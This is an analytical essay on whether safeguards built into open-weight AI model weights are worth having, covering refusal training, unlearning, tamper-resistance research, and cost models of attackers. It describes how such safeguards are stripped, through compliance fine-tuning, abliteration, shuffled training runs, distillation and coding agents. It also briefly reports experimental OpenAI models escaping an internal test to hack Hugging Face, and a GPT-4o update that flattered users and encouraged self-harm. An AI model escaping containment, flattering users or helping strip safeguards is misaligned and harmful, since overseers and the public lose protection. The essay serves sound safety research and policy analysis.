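# Are safeguards built into open-weight AI models worth having if they can be removed or the model retrained?

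## What is a weight-level safeguard, and what is the objection to it?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces from a given input. A small language model has a few billion of them, and the largest have trillions. Meta's Llama, the DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi series are open-weight. ChatGPT and Claude are closed. The user sends a prompt to the company's servers and gets a response back, but the model stays on those servers, as Kim (2026) explains in *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*.

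A weight-level safeguard is a protection against misuse built into a model's weights rather than into the software around them. For example, a developer might train a model to decline requests for help with a biological weapon, or might leave the relevant biology out of its training data. Critics object that this effort is wasted because anyone who has the weights can change them, and because other models exist without the protection.

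Open-weight models are now close enough to the best closed ones for the question to matter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the two groups on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had private models at those levels sooner, so the true gap could be greater. People also use open-weight models a great deal. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, though, and its figures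 exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

### How training puts knowledge and refusals into a model

In pretraining, the developer starts with a language model whose weights are random and trains it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming, and any virology the text contains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward.

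Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset. It adjusts the model in the same way as the original training but starts from what the model has already learned, so it needs far less computing. A bank can fine-tune a general model on its customer correspondence, and someone else can fine-tune the same model on virology protocols.

Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them, until the model is likely to decline such requests. Kim calls the result "behavioral, not epistemic", meaning that the training changes how the model responds to a dangerous question but leaves its knowledge in place. An attacker therefore doesn't need to teach the model that knowledge, only to stop it from refusing. One way is to fine-tune it on examples of compliance. Another, which hobbyists call abliteration, is to find the pattern of internal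 activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights so that the pattern no longer appears.

### What a developer gives up on release

Most of the protection around a closed model is outside the weights. The company filters prompts and responses, keeps logs, verifies some customers' identities, and bans accounts. If something goes wrong, it can patch or withdraw the model.

Very little of this still works once the weights are published. A filter is a separate program, so a person who runs the model at home can leave it out. Casper and colleagues think it is valuable for developers to ship filters alongside the weights, but they also call such tools trivial to disable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai. The company can put safeguards on the service it hosts, but they no longer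 apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware.

The user can also alter the model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. Deliberate alteration is common. Modified open-weight image models have become the usual tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, partly because they run offline, without moderation. For text models, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that a search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found some 7,000 versions that people had tuned to remove safeguards.

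Companies also lose the ability to monitor how the model is used, because someone who plans an attack with a local copy leaves no log on a company's server. Kim allows for some exceptions, such as open models that a cloud provider hosts, but an attacker has no reason to choose one of those.

A developer also cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and cannot be rolled back in this way. OpenAI could stop distributing it, which would make it harder to find, but could not stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. The UK AI Security Institute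 (AISI), a government body that tests models, takes the same view in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the options of detecting misuse, improving safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing the model as "lost permanently" on release.

AISI lists permanence among the benefits of open-weight models, because users can depend on a model that no provider can change or retire. But permanence also makes safeguards harder to design. A closed developer that learns of a new attack can respond the next day, while an open-weight developer has to get the protection right before release, and it must then hold against methods invented later.

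### Why the protection has to be in the weights, and the two ways to put it there

If users can discard everything around the weights, only safeguards in the weights themselves come with every copy. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, compares making such safeguards tamper-resistant to designing a clock's gears so that even someone with the clock and a full toolkit could not make it show a certain number. The essay says this has proved about as hard for AI models as it would be for clocks.

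Casper and colleagues sort the technical work on open-weight risk into five kinds. Three (testing models under tampering, releasing in stages, and tracing where copies go) help people decide about a release or follow its effects, and the other two change the weights.

Developers add one family of safeguards after the model has learned the dangerous material. This family includes refusal training and unlearning, which is training that tries to erase or suppress knowledge the model already has. Researchers have also built tamper-resistant versions of both, which train the model to withstand later fine-tuning meant to undo the safeguard. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much effort it withstands, in training steps, data or money, before the blocked ability returns.

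The other family of safeguards works through the choice of training data. In data filtering, the developer builds a classifier to find text on a dangerous subject and removes that text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. An attacker must then supply the missing knowledge rather than uncover knowledge the model still holds. Kim points out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a user's prompt or a search tool. Developers can also add text. Kim describes experiments in which researchers raised the share of pretraining documents about well-behaved AI so that the model would learn good conduct early.

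Outsiders can rarely check which of these things a developer has done. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the formal definition of open source. A person can therefore have all of a model's weights and still not know what text it was trained on. Casper and colleagues also complain that developers' documentation often omits how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to compare a filtering method that worked with one that did not.

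### The objection in four premises

Spelled out, the case against weight-level safeguards runs like this:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can undo any safeguard in them.
2. If undoing it is too hard, an attacker can train a comparable model from scratch without it.
3. If that is too expensive, an attacker can use another model that lacks it.
4. A safeguard that attackers can get round does not reduce misuse.

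Therefore the effort that goes into weight-level safeguards is misplaced.

The parts of this argument come from different people. The common short version goes straight from premise 1 to the conclusion and leaves out premise 4, although the conclusion depends mostly on it. Premises 2 and 3 become relevant if somebody builds a safeguard that is very costly to remove.

People who build safeguards accept premise 1. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that practical techniques "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". Casper, who works mainly on making safeguards more robust, said much the same in the 2025 talk. Government testers agree. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying)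 than other open-weight Chinese models it had evaluated, but added that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

Each of these concessions includes the word "enough", or something like it, without a figure for the work required. That work differs between the two families. Stripping refusals from a model restores a virology assistant only if the model learned virology in the first place. The work is also greater for the first attacker than for those who follow. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Anyone who finds one of those only has to download it.

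Premise 2 is also largely undisputed. Nothing in a published model can stop somebody else from training a new one, and developers already train models without serious safeguards. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that this puts a ceiling on how much tamper resistance is useful, because nobody will pay more to strip a safeguard than to train the same model from scratch. The essay suggests that the real ceiling is probably lower, since full training covers much material unrelated to the intended misuse, while an attacker who fine-tunes may need only the relevant part. The ceiling also falls as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. It could still be high today for the largest models, and the premise as stated does not specify which attackers could afford to reach it.

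Premise 3 is more contentious. In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a version of it, arguing that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. Stoica was speaking of limits on access to powerful models in general, but the reasoning also applies to safeguards in weights. An episode from July 2026 gives it some support. Experimental OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial American models refused to look at some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model, which analysed it. The staff had a legitimate purpose, but an attacker could have switched models just as easily.

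However, whether a substitute exists depends on the task. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model that can build cyber exploits on its own and was released without meaningful safeguards, so a would-be hacker has a substitute. This doesn't show that an equally good one exists for work on pathogens, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. The answer also depends on the date, because on the day a developer releases an open-weight model more capable than any before it, no other open-weight model can match it.

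OpenAI reasoned along the lines of premise 3 when it released gpt-oss. Before the release, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. This is a judgement about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already get. Özcan and colleagues call the standard a moving target. Each release that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer who waits for a rival to release first will find the test easier to pass.

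That leaves premise 4, which defenders of safeguards reject outright. Kim concedes that pretraining-stage methods would make protection harder but not impossible to remove, and replies that the added difficulty matters when removal is currently trivial. The premise holds for an attacker who will use whatever resources removal takes, but not for one who gives up after an afternoon. Settling it therefore requires facts about who attempts misuse and what resources they have, not just proof that safeguards can be bypassed.

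Once the defence depends on the cost of removing a safeguard, premise 3 is a bigger problem for it than premise 1, because an attacker will take whichever route is cheapest. A safeguard that costs a million dollars to remove gives no protection against someone who can download an equally useful model without the safeguard for free, but it may help a great deal where no such model exists.

### Who makes the objection, and who answers it

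*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* gives the clearest short statement of the objection, in order to refute it. It is a position paper posted on a web forum and, by its own account, written within a single day. It starts from the premise that a model cannot help an attacker if it either lacks the harmful knowledge or always refuses to provide it. The objection, which the paper calls the "ease of safeguard tampering argument", is that attackers can remove refusals by fine-tuning or by editing the weights, so work on making refusals robust is futile.

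The paper calls that reasoning flawed. It cites methods that keep refusal rates high after some attacks, or that spread the refusal mechanism across many parameters so that no single edit removes it, and concludes that research can make tampering more costly. This is the right kind of reply to premise 4, but it is incomplete. The paper does not discuss substitutes, and its answer depends on how much gains in tamper resistance raise the attacker's costs, which it suggests measuring in future work.

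One commenter on the paper doubted that keeping models ignorant of harmful knowledge would protect against misuse for long, because future models may go on learning after release or may infer harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge. The commenter thought robust refusal was a better long-term hope, but worried that the word "promising" would make policymakers too confident. They suggested that a pause in AI development might be the best option if robust safeguards could not be achieved in time. A co-author of the paper agreed that nobody yet knows whether such safeguards are possible.

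A second commenter found it hard to believe that a developer's prohibitions would hold in open-weight agents that plan, spend money and build other agents for owners free to modify them at will. Even if dangerous material were removed from the training set, the agents could still look it up on the public internet. This objection is strong against the expectation that a weight-level safeguard will bind every owner indefinitely, but weaker against the claim that it makes misuse slower or more expensive for a while, which is all that Casper and colleagues say for their methods.

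*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* is more pessimistic than the position paper and more careful about costs. It accepts premises 1 and 2 and adds that AI models are getting better at machine-learning engineering, which the others mostly leave out. An attacker may soon be able to use another model to remove a safeguard. Attackers would then need little skill, and the cost of computing would be the only substantial barrier left. The essay calls the outlook "quite grim" for biological risk, but it does not draw the objection's conclusion. It treats safeguards as a way to gain time for other defences, and it recommends that researchers find out whether tamper resistance grows with model size before anyone gives up on safeguarding large models.

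Özcan and colleagues are more hopeful. They acknowledge criticism that unlearning and tamper-resistant designs either weaken useful abilities or fail to hold, but think it "far too early to dismiss their efficacy". They would not rely on these methods alone. They also want society to prepare, for example through stricter screening of DNA orders, and want common standards for deciding which models to release. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom Hall also interviewed, would likewise look beyond the model, to the permissions an AI agent receives and the isolated environment it runs in. This is sensible advice for honest operators, but it does little to stop malicious ones because they set the permissions themselves.

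The argument reached a wider public after the July hack. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an open letter in which Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others urged the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never favoured a ban, and asked for government testing of every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed. He wrote that whether open models pose an increased risk, and whether anyone can mitigate it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". For an open-weight model, testers would have to hold the weights and try to strip the safeguards, because a determined attacker would run the stripped version. Casper and colleagues list the design of such tests as an open problem, and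 Casper's talk describes a big gap between what researchers have shown about tampering and how much these tests are used in practice.

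## How should the value of a removable safeguard be measured?

A test can measure how much training or money it takes to remove a safeguard, say 500 training steps or 40 dollars of rented computing. Whether the safeguard was worth building also depends on what else an attacker could have done with the money and how many attackers the expense would put off.

### The cheapest route

Suppose someone wants a particular ability, such as competent help with a virology protocol. They can take a safeguarded open-weight model and remove the safeguard, at removal cost R. They can train a comparable model without the safeguard, at retraining cost T. Or they can get the same help from a substitute, at cost S. They will presumably choose whichever is cheapest, so the cost they face is

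C = min(R, T, S)

where "min" means the smallest of the three numbers. All three have to be costs of reaching the same level of performance. A weak model that anyone can download for nothing is not a substitute for a strong one unless it is good enough for the attacker's purpose.

Raising one of these costs therefore achieves nothing unless it is the lowest. If removing the safeguard costs $1,000 and a substitute costs $300, doubling the removal cost changes nothing, because attackers would already use the substitute.

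This also limits how much any safeguard can add. The attacker's alternative, A, is the cheaper of T and S. If removal initially costs R₀, a better safeguard can raise the attacker's cost by at most A − R₀, or by nothing if the alternative was already cheaper. For example, if removal initially costs $10 and the alternative costs $300, even a perfect safeguard can add at most $290.

The essay on biological risk that compared tamper resistance to a clock's gears makes this argument with retraining as the alternative. Including substitute models makes the ceiling more general and often lower, since downloading one usually costs less than retraining.

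Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) had earlier used the same idea as a design goal in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". They proposed measuring how much computing an attacker saves by starting from the released model instead of from random weights, with the target performance held fixed. In the notation above, this is T − R, measured in computing. The saving is large for an ordinary model and zero or negative for an ideal "self-destructing" model. For attackers who are short of data, they also proposed measuring how much better the released model performs than a randomly initialized one after both have trained on the same few examples.

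They tested the second measure by training a very small language model to resist learning to identify a person's gender from a biography, while keeping its ability to identify the person's profession. After fine-tuning on the blocked task, the model did about as well as one that had started from random weights, so the safeguard had reached the maximum on this measure. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, pursued the same goal with classifiers and image generators. They reported that fine-tuning a protected model took about as much effort as training from scratch, or more, and they describe training from scratch as the adversary's worst case.

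A safeguard can add no more to an attacker's costs than the cost of training a replacement model. For Henderson and colleagues' tiny model, that limit is low because training another model on so narrow a task is cheap, so a safeguard that reaches it achieves less. Training a replacement for a large language model costs far more, although that cost is falling. A safeguard on such a model could therefore add more cost, but the two experiments give little reason to think it could add the full cost of a replacement.

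### What counts towards the cost

Researchers often measure how hard a safeguard is to remove by the number of fine-tuning steps required, which is easy to count. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort as competing measures, and say the lack of a common one makes results hard to compare. They also warn that an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If paying for computing were the only obstacle, a safeguard of that strength would stop hardly anyone who seriously wanted to remove it.

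Removing a safeguard also takes skill. Somebody has to choose a method, find or write the training code, and fix it when it fails. Code that runs a short fine-tuning job will usually run a long one too, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 costs more money but doesn't require a better engineer. The number of training steps is therefore a poor measure of the skill needed to remove a safeguard.

An attacker also needs data. Examples of a model complying with requests are easy to find, but teaching a model a subject it never learned requires texts on that subject. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether obtaining those texts is a serious obstacle. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out formal conditions for a successful defence, assumes that the attacker already has enough data. Because this ignores the effort of obtaining data, it if anything makes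 removal look easier than it is. The same paper warns that researchers who collect harmful examples to build safeguards could supply attackers with data by publishing them.

An estimate of what it takes to remove a safeguard should also count the runs that fail. Henderson and colleagues gave their simulated attacker 50 trials with different settings, and an estimate based only on the best trial would leave out the other 49. Whether a run succeeds can also depend on chance. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated published attacks on two tamper-resistant models and found that changing the random order of the training examples could make a defence fail. If an attack works in one run out of five, attackers will pay for five runs on average. They also have to recognise the run that worked, which for a question about pathogens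 may take more biology than they know.

Time and the risk of detection are harder to measure in dollars. Fine-tuning a model on one's own machine is almost undetectable. Renting computing power leaves an account and a payment record, and training a large model from scratch requires enough hardware that a supplier might ask what it is for. Someone who fears prison may care more about a small chance of being caught than about the entire computing bill, and so may not choose the cheapest route.

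Of all these requirements, capable AI agents seem most likely to reduce the need for skill. Removing a safeguard is mostly ordinary machine-learning engineering, with a score that shows whether the last attempt helped. An agent can read the error message, change the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and start another run without supervision, which also makes failed runs less of a burden. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* treats this kind of help as a distinct source of risk for open-weight biology models, some of whose developers have left dangerous viral sequences out of the training data. It concludes that leaving them out slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them, because anyone can fine-tune the model on public data.

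Someone using an agent still has to pay for the computing, though, and the agent can't download data that nobody has published. Agents make retraining easier too, so the ceiling also falls.

### From cost to harm prevented

A higher cost does some good only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose each would-be attacker has a budget, meaning the most they would spend to get the model's help. If a better safeguard raises the cost from C₀ to C₁, it prices out the people whose budgets are at least C₀ but less than C₁. People with smaller budgets had already given up, and people with larger ones will pay. The expected benefit is a sum over the people it prices out:

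benefit = Σ (p × u × h)

Here p is the chance that the person would have succeeded with the model's help, u is the share of that chance due to the model, and h is the harm that success would do. If someone has a 2 percent chance of success with the model and a 1 percent chance without it, u is one half. If a textbook would have helped just as much, u is zero and so is the safeguard's benefit, which is why marginal risk matters.

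This benefit has to be weighed against the cost of building the safeguard and any damage to honest uses of the model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires a protected model to stay about as good at harmless tasks as the original. It treats the ability to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes as desirable but optional. The paper predicts that if a safeguard blocks such fine-tuning, people who mean no harm will want to undo it. If one of them publishes the unprotected model, attackers can use it too.

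All numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people in four budget bands want to misuse a model. In every band, the model accounts for half of a person's chance of success, and each successful attack does 100 units of harm. Retraining costs $5 million, more than any of them can pay.

| Budget per person (invented) | People | Chance of success with the model | Expected harm owed to the model |
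|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 600 | 0.1% | 30 |
| $400 | 300 | 1% | 150 |
| $5,000 | 90 | 4% | 180 |
| $1 million | 10 | 20% | 100 |

The last column is the number of people times their chance of success, times one half, times 100. It adds up to 460 units, the most that any safeguard on this model could prevent.

Removal costs $10 at first, so everyone can afford it. The developer then raises the cost to $200, and later to $10,000. The next table shows the harm prevented at each stage, first with no substitute available and then with an equally useful substitute that costs $500.

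| Removal cost | Cost faced, no substitute | Harm prevented | Cost faced, $500 substitute | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 0 | $10 | 0 |
| $200 | $200 | 30 | $200 | 30 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 360 | $500 | 180 |

Raising the cost to $200 prices out 600 of the 1,000 people but prevents less than 7 percent of the harm, because those who give up at $50 were unlikely to succeed anyway. Counting the people a safeguard deters can therefore greatly overstate how much harm it prevents.

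Raising the removal cost further, to $10,000, does much more good, but only if there is no substitute. If there is one, the benefit stops growing at 180 units, because the 90 people who each have $5,000 buy the substitute and carry on. Whatever the developer spent on raising the removal cost above $500 was then wasted. If the substitute were free, every value in the last column would be zero.

The benefit also grows in jumps. Without a substitute, a removal cost of $401 does as much good as one of $4,999, because nobody in the example has a budget between those figures. Real budgets are surely less tidy, but they may well cluster, and a tenfold gain in tamper resistance could prevent a great deal of harm or almost none, depending on where the clusters fall. Estimating the benefit therefore requires data on those budgets as well as measurements of the safeguard.

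### When a safeguard that attackers can get round is worthless

A safeguard can reduce misuse even if attackers can get round it, so the objection's fourth premise is false as a general rule. In the $200 row, anyone with $200 can remove the safeguard, but 600 people don't have $200 to spend on it, and some of them would have succeeded if the safeguard hadn't been there.

Physical security measures are considered useful even though they can be defeated. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The expert is assumed to get in eventually, but a buyer can still use the rating, for instance by having a guard pass every ten minutes.

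Fifteen minutes of resistance is worth less in an open-weight model than in a safe, for two reasons. A burglar has to hurry because somebody may come, whereas a person who has downloaded a model can work on it at home for a year. And opening one safe doesn't open others of the same make, while one person who removes a model's safeguards can post the result for everyone. The comparison still supports the narrower point that resistance can be valuable without being absolute, provided that somebody states what the safeguard withstands, from whom and for how long.

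*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines this distinction formally. A model has "strong resistance" if no amount of training takes it past a set threshold of harmfulness, and "weak resistance" if training takes it past the threshold only after more steps than the attacker is able to run. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that anything short of strong resistance is worthless.

However, weak resistance is easy to overstate because the attacker chooses the budget after the developer has released the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models and found that continuing the same harmful fine-tuning raised harmfulness in all 72 runs against defended models. It concludes that, in most cases, current defences delay malicious fine-tuning but do not prevent it. A result at one budget is no evidence about a larger one, so the paper recommends tracking the attack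 as it continues and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. A developer could then publish a curve of recovered ability against money spent, which would be much more useful for the sum above than a statement that the model resisted 1,000 steps.

Premise 4 is true if a free substitute gives the same help, since C is then zero whatever the developer does. It is also true if every attacker has a large budget, as a state weapons programme might. Without the first three bands in the example, raising the removal cost to $10,000 would prevent nothing.

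Suppose the ten people with $1 million each would do a hundred times more harm than the table assumes. The safeguard would prevent only a small fraction of the total harm, and a critic could fairly say that it fails to solve the problem. But it would still prevent the same 360 units of harm if no substitutes were available.

There is a better argument for the premise when it comes to the very worst harms. Qi and colleagues observe that most stakeholders care mainly about worst-case security, because a safeguard that fails against an adversary has failed to prevent the critical harm. They add in a footnote that some defences may still be valuable for making attacks harder on average. Which view is right depends on whether harms add up. The sum assumes they do, so two attacks are twice as bad as one. If the first successful attack does all the damage, what matters is the chance that anyone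 succeeds.

In the example, that chance is about 99.99 percent with no effective safeguard, and raising the removal cost to $10,000 with no substitute available lowers it only to 99.7 percent. Premise 4 would be nearly true there, but this is because the invented success rates are so high. If each rate were a thousand times lower, which seems closer to the case of a pandemic weapon, the chance that anyone succeeds would fall from about 0.92 percent to 0.56 percent. The safeguard would then reduce the probability of a catastrophe by roughly two fifths, even though any of the ten richest people could remove it.

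The value of a safeguard can also depend on what the attacker knows. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a defence that rescales parts of a model so that its answers stay almost the same but ordinary fine-tuning makes it break down. At strong enough settings, the model broke down at every learning rate they tried. They also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by inserting extra layers, and that the resources this takes grow in proportion to the size of the model.

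They therefore separate a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime", where motivated attackers vary in skill and budget. Their defence is useful in the safety regime but offers only limited guarantees in the security regime. R in the sum therefore differs from person to person, and a published recipe or a helpful agent can lower it for someone who would otherwise face a high value.

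### Attackers who could train their own model

A threat model states who the attacker is and what they can do. In research on tamper resistance, it often excludes anyone who could afford to build the model themselves. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes an attacker whose computing budget is too small to train a language model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers with the budget to "distill the model", which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Distillation can be much cheaper than training from scratch, so an estimate of T has to include it.

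The exclusion is reasonable as far as it goes. A safeguard in one model's weights can't stop an attacker who doesn't need those weights, so it would be odd to mark it down for failing to. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* acknowledges this limit in its limitations section. It leaves such attackers to compute governance, meaning controls on access to the hardware for large training runs, and assumes that training a highly capable model will remain too expensive for most attackers.

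But the exclusion concedes premise 2 of the objection for everyone who can afford to retrain, and that group grows as retraining gets cheaper. In the example without a substitute, a removal cost of $10,000 prevented 360 units of harm while retraining cost $5 million. If the retraining cost falls to $4,000, the 90 people with $5,000 each can train their own model, and the harm prevented drops to 180 units, just as it did when a $500 substitute appeared. This happens without any attack on the safeguard, so a test of its tamper resistance would give the same result as on the day of release.

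The exclusion also accounts only for T, the cost of training a comparable model. An attacker who can't afford that is within the threat model but may still be able to download a different model. A defence can therefore meet its stated goal against that attacker without preventing any harm. To claim that a safeguard reduces misuse, a developer would need to report three things that tamper-resistance experiments don't measure: what a comparable model costs to train, what the nearest substitute costs to use, and roughly how many people have budgets below both.

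## How hard is it to remove a safeguard added after training?

Safeguards added after training are cheap to remove. Casper and colleagues reviewed tests in which researchers attacked such safeguards, including many built by other people. Refusal training and unlearning consistently failed within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and even methods designed to resist tampering withstood only several hundred. The review estimates that thousands of steps can cost as little as tens of dollars, so the computing part of the removal cost R is probably a few dollars.

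Developers often report that their safeguards withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. These figures look higher than those given in training steps partly because each step usually processes a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 32 come to about 310 steps. But some developers claimed resistance well beyond a few hundred steps, and those claims did not hold up when other researchers changed small details of the tests.

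### How the main methods work

Each layer of a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Text about viruses produces different activations from text about cooking. Refusal training rewards the model for declining, regardless of the activations that led to the answer. The other methods try to change the activations or the knowledge behind them.

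For unlearning, the developer assembles a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of text on things the model should still know. Training then makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady. Some methods, such as NPO, do this by penalising the model for producing the forget text. Others, such as RMU and RepNoise, push the activations that dangerous text produces towards random noise, so that later layers receive no useful information.

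Circuit breaking applies a similar idea to harmful answers. The developer trains the model so that handling harmful content disrupts its internal processing and it produces nonsense. This doesn't depend on the model detecting and refusing a dangerous request. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that circuit breaking can stop a model from using dangerous material pasted into the prompt, although this protection does not survive tampering.

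RepNoise was designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning after release, but none of these methods simulates such an attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did so with a method called TAR, for "tampering attack resistance". The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. A training program then repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, checks how much of the blocked ability has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

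λ₁ · B(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · K(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and B is a penalty that is high when the attack has worked. K is a penalty for losing harmless abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two penalties. Without K, training could satisfy the formula by filling the model with noise, which would make it very tamper-resistant but useless.

The choice of B mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had earlier rewarded a model for making the attacker's prediction error large. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a large language model, the error rose sharply for the first few simulated steps and then fell, so an attacker only had to keep training. They got better results by rewarding the model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word after the attack. The attacker then made little progress at any point in the simulation.

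### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Despite its name, unlearning mostly seems to stop a model from using knowledge that is still in its weights.

The clearest evidence that knowledge can survive unlearning comes from tests that give the model no chance to relearn it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, describes a model that had undergone unlearning to remove biology knowledge. Researchers tested it on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. By intervening in the model's activations, without changing its weights, they brought its score to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. Nobody had given the model any new biology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

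Fine-tuning can have the same effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests by Deeb and Roger that recovered more than 88 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. It also cites work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks partly undid unlearning. If a model answers virology questions better after training on customer-service dialogues, which contain no virology, the training has only made existing knowledge accessible again.

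An attacker may need only a few examples to lift a suppression, or none on the dangerous subject itself, whereas teaching a model knowledge it lacks takes longer the more it lacks. A developer who suppresses ten times as much knowledge in the same way may therefore not make the safeguard any harder to remove.

A model that never learned the subject and one that has merely stopped using what it learned will both score about 25 percent on WMDP-Bio, the same as guessing among four answers. Qi and colleagues add that scores on WMDP, the larger benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio, can be unrelated to whether a model has really unlearned certain kinds of weapons knowledge. The only way to find out whether the knowledge is still there is to tamper with the model and see how quickly the score recovers.

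### What happened to TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues did tamper with their models, more thoroughly than anyone before them. They ran up to 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning, with up to 5,000 steps. An undefended model answered 70.5 percent of the biology questions correctly. One older safeguard lowered the score to 33.2 percent, but the attacks raised it back to an average of 60.1 percent. They reported that TAR resisted the attacks far better than a dozen alternatives and concluded that tamper resistance was "a tractable problem".

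Qi and colleagues then re-tested TAR and RepNoise. They used the protected models that the developers had released, and only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the models could withstand. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. However, their test code presented the examples in the same order every time, and the defence could fail when Qi and colleagues shuffled them.

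Three other small changes altered the results: a different program for the same fine-tuning, slightly different training settings, and a different format for the test questions. An attacker could make these changes without understanding how the defence works, and might even make them by accident. A defence that depends on such details is probably fitted too closely to the attacks its developers tried.

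Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found the same inconsistency in TAR. Models with TAR were harder to tamper with than models with no safeguard, but the same attack could fail from one random starting point and succeed from another.

Qi and colleagues accept that these methods may still make an attacker's work harder in some cases. They object mainly to claims that go beyond the evidence, because a developer or legislator who reads that a safeguard withstands 5,000 steps may approve a release on that basis.

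### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Until recently, each research group tested its own defence in its own way, which made results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected with published defences, including circuit breaking and TAR.

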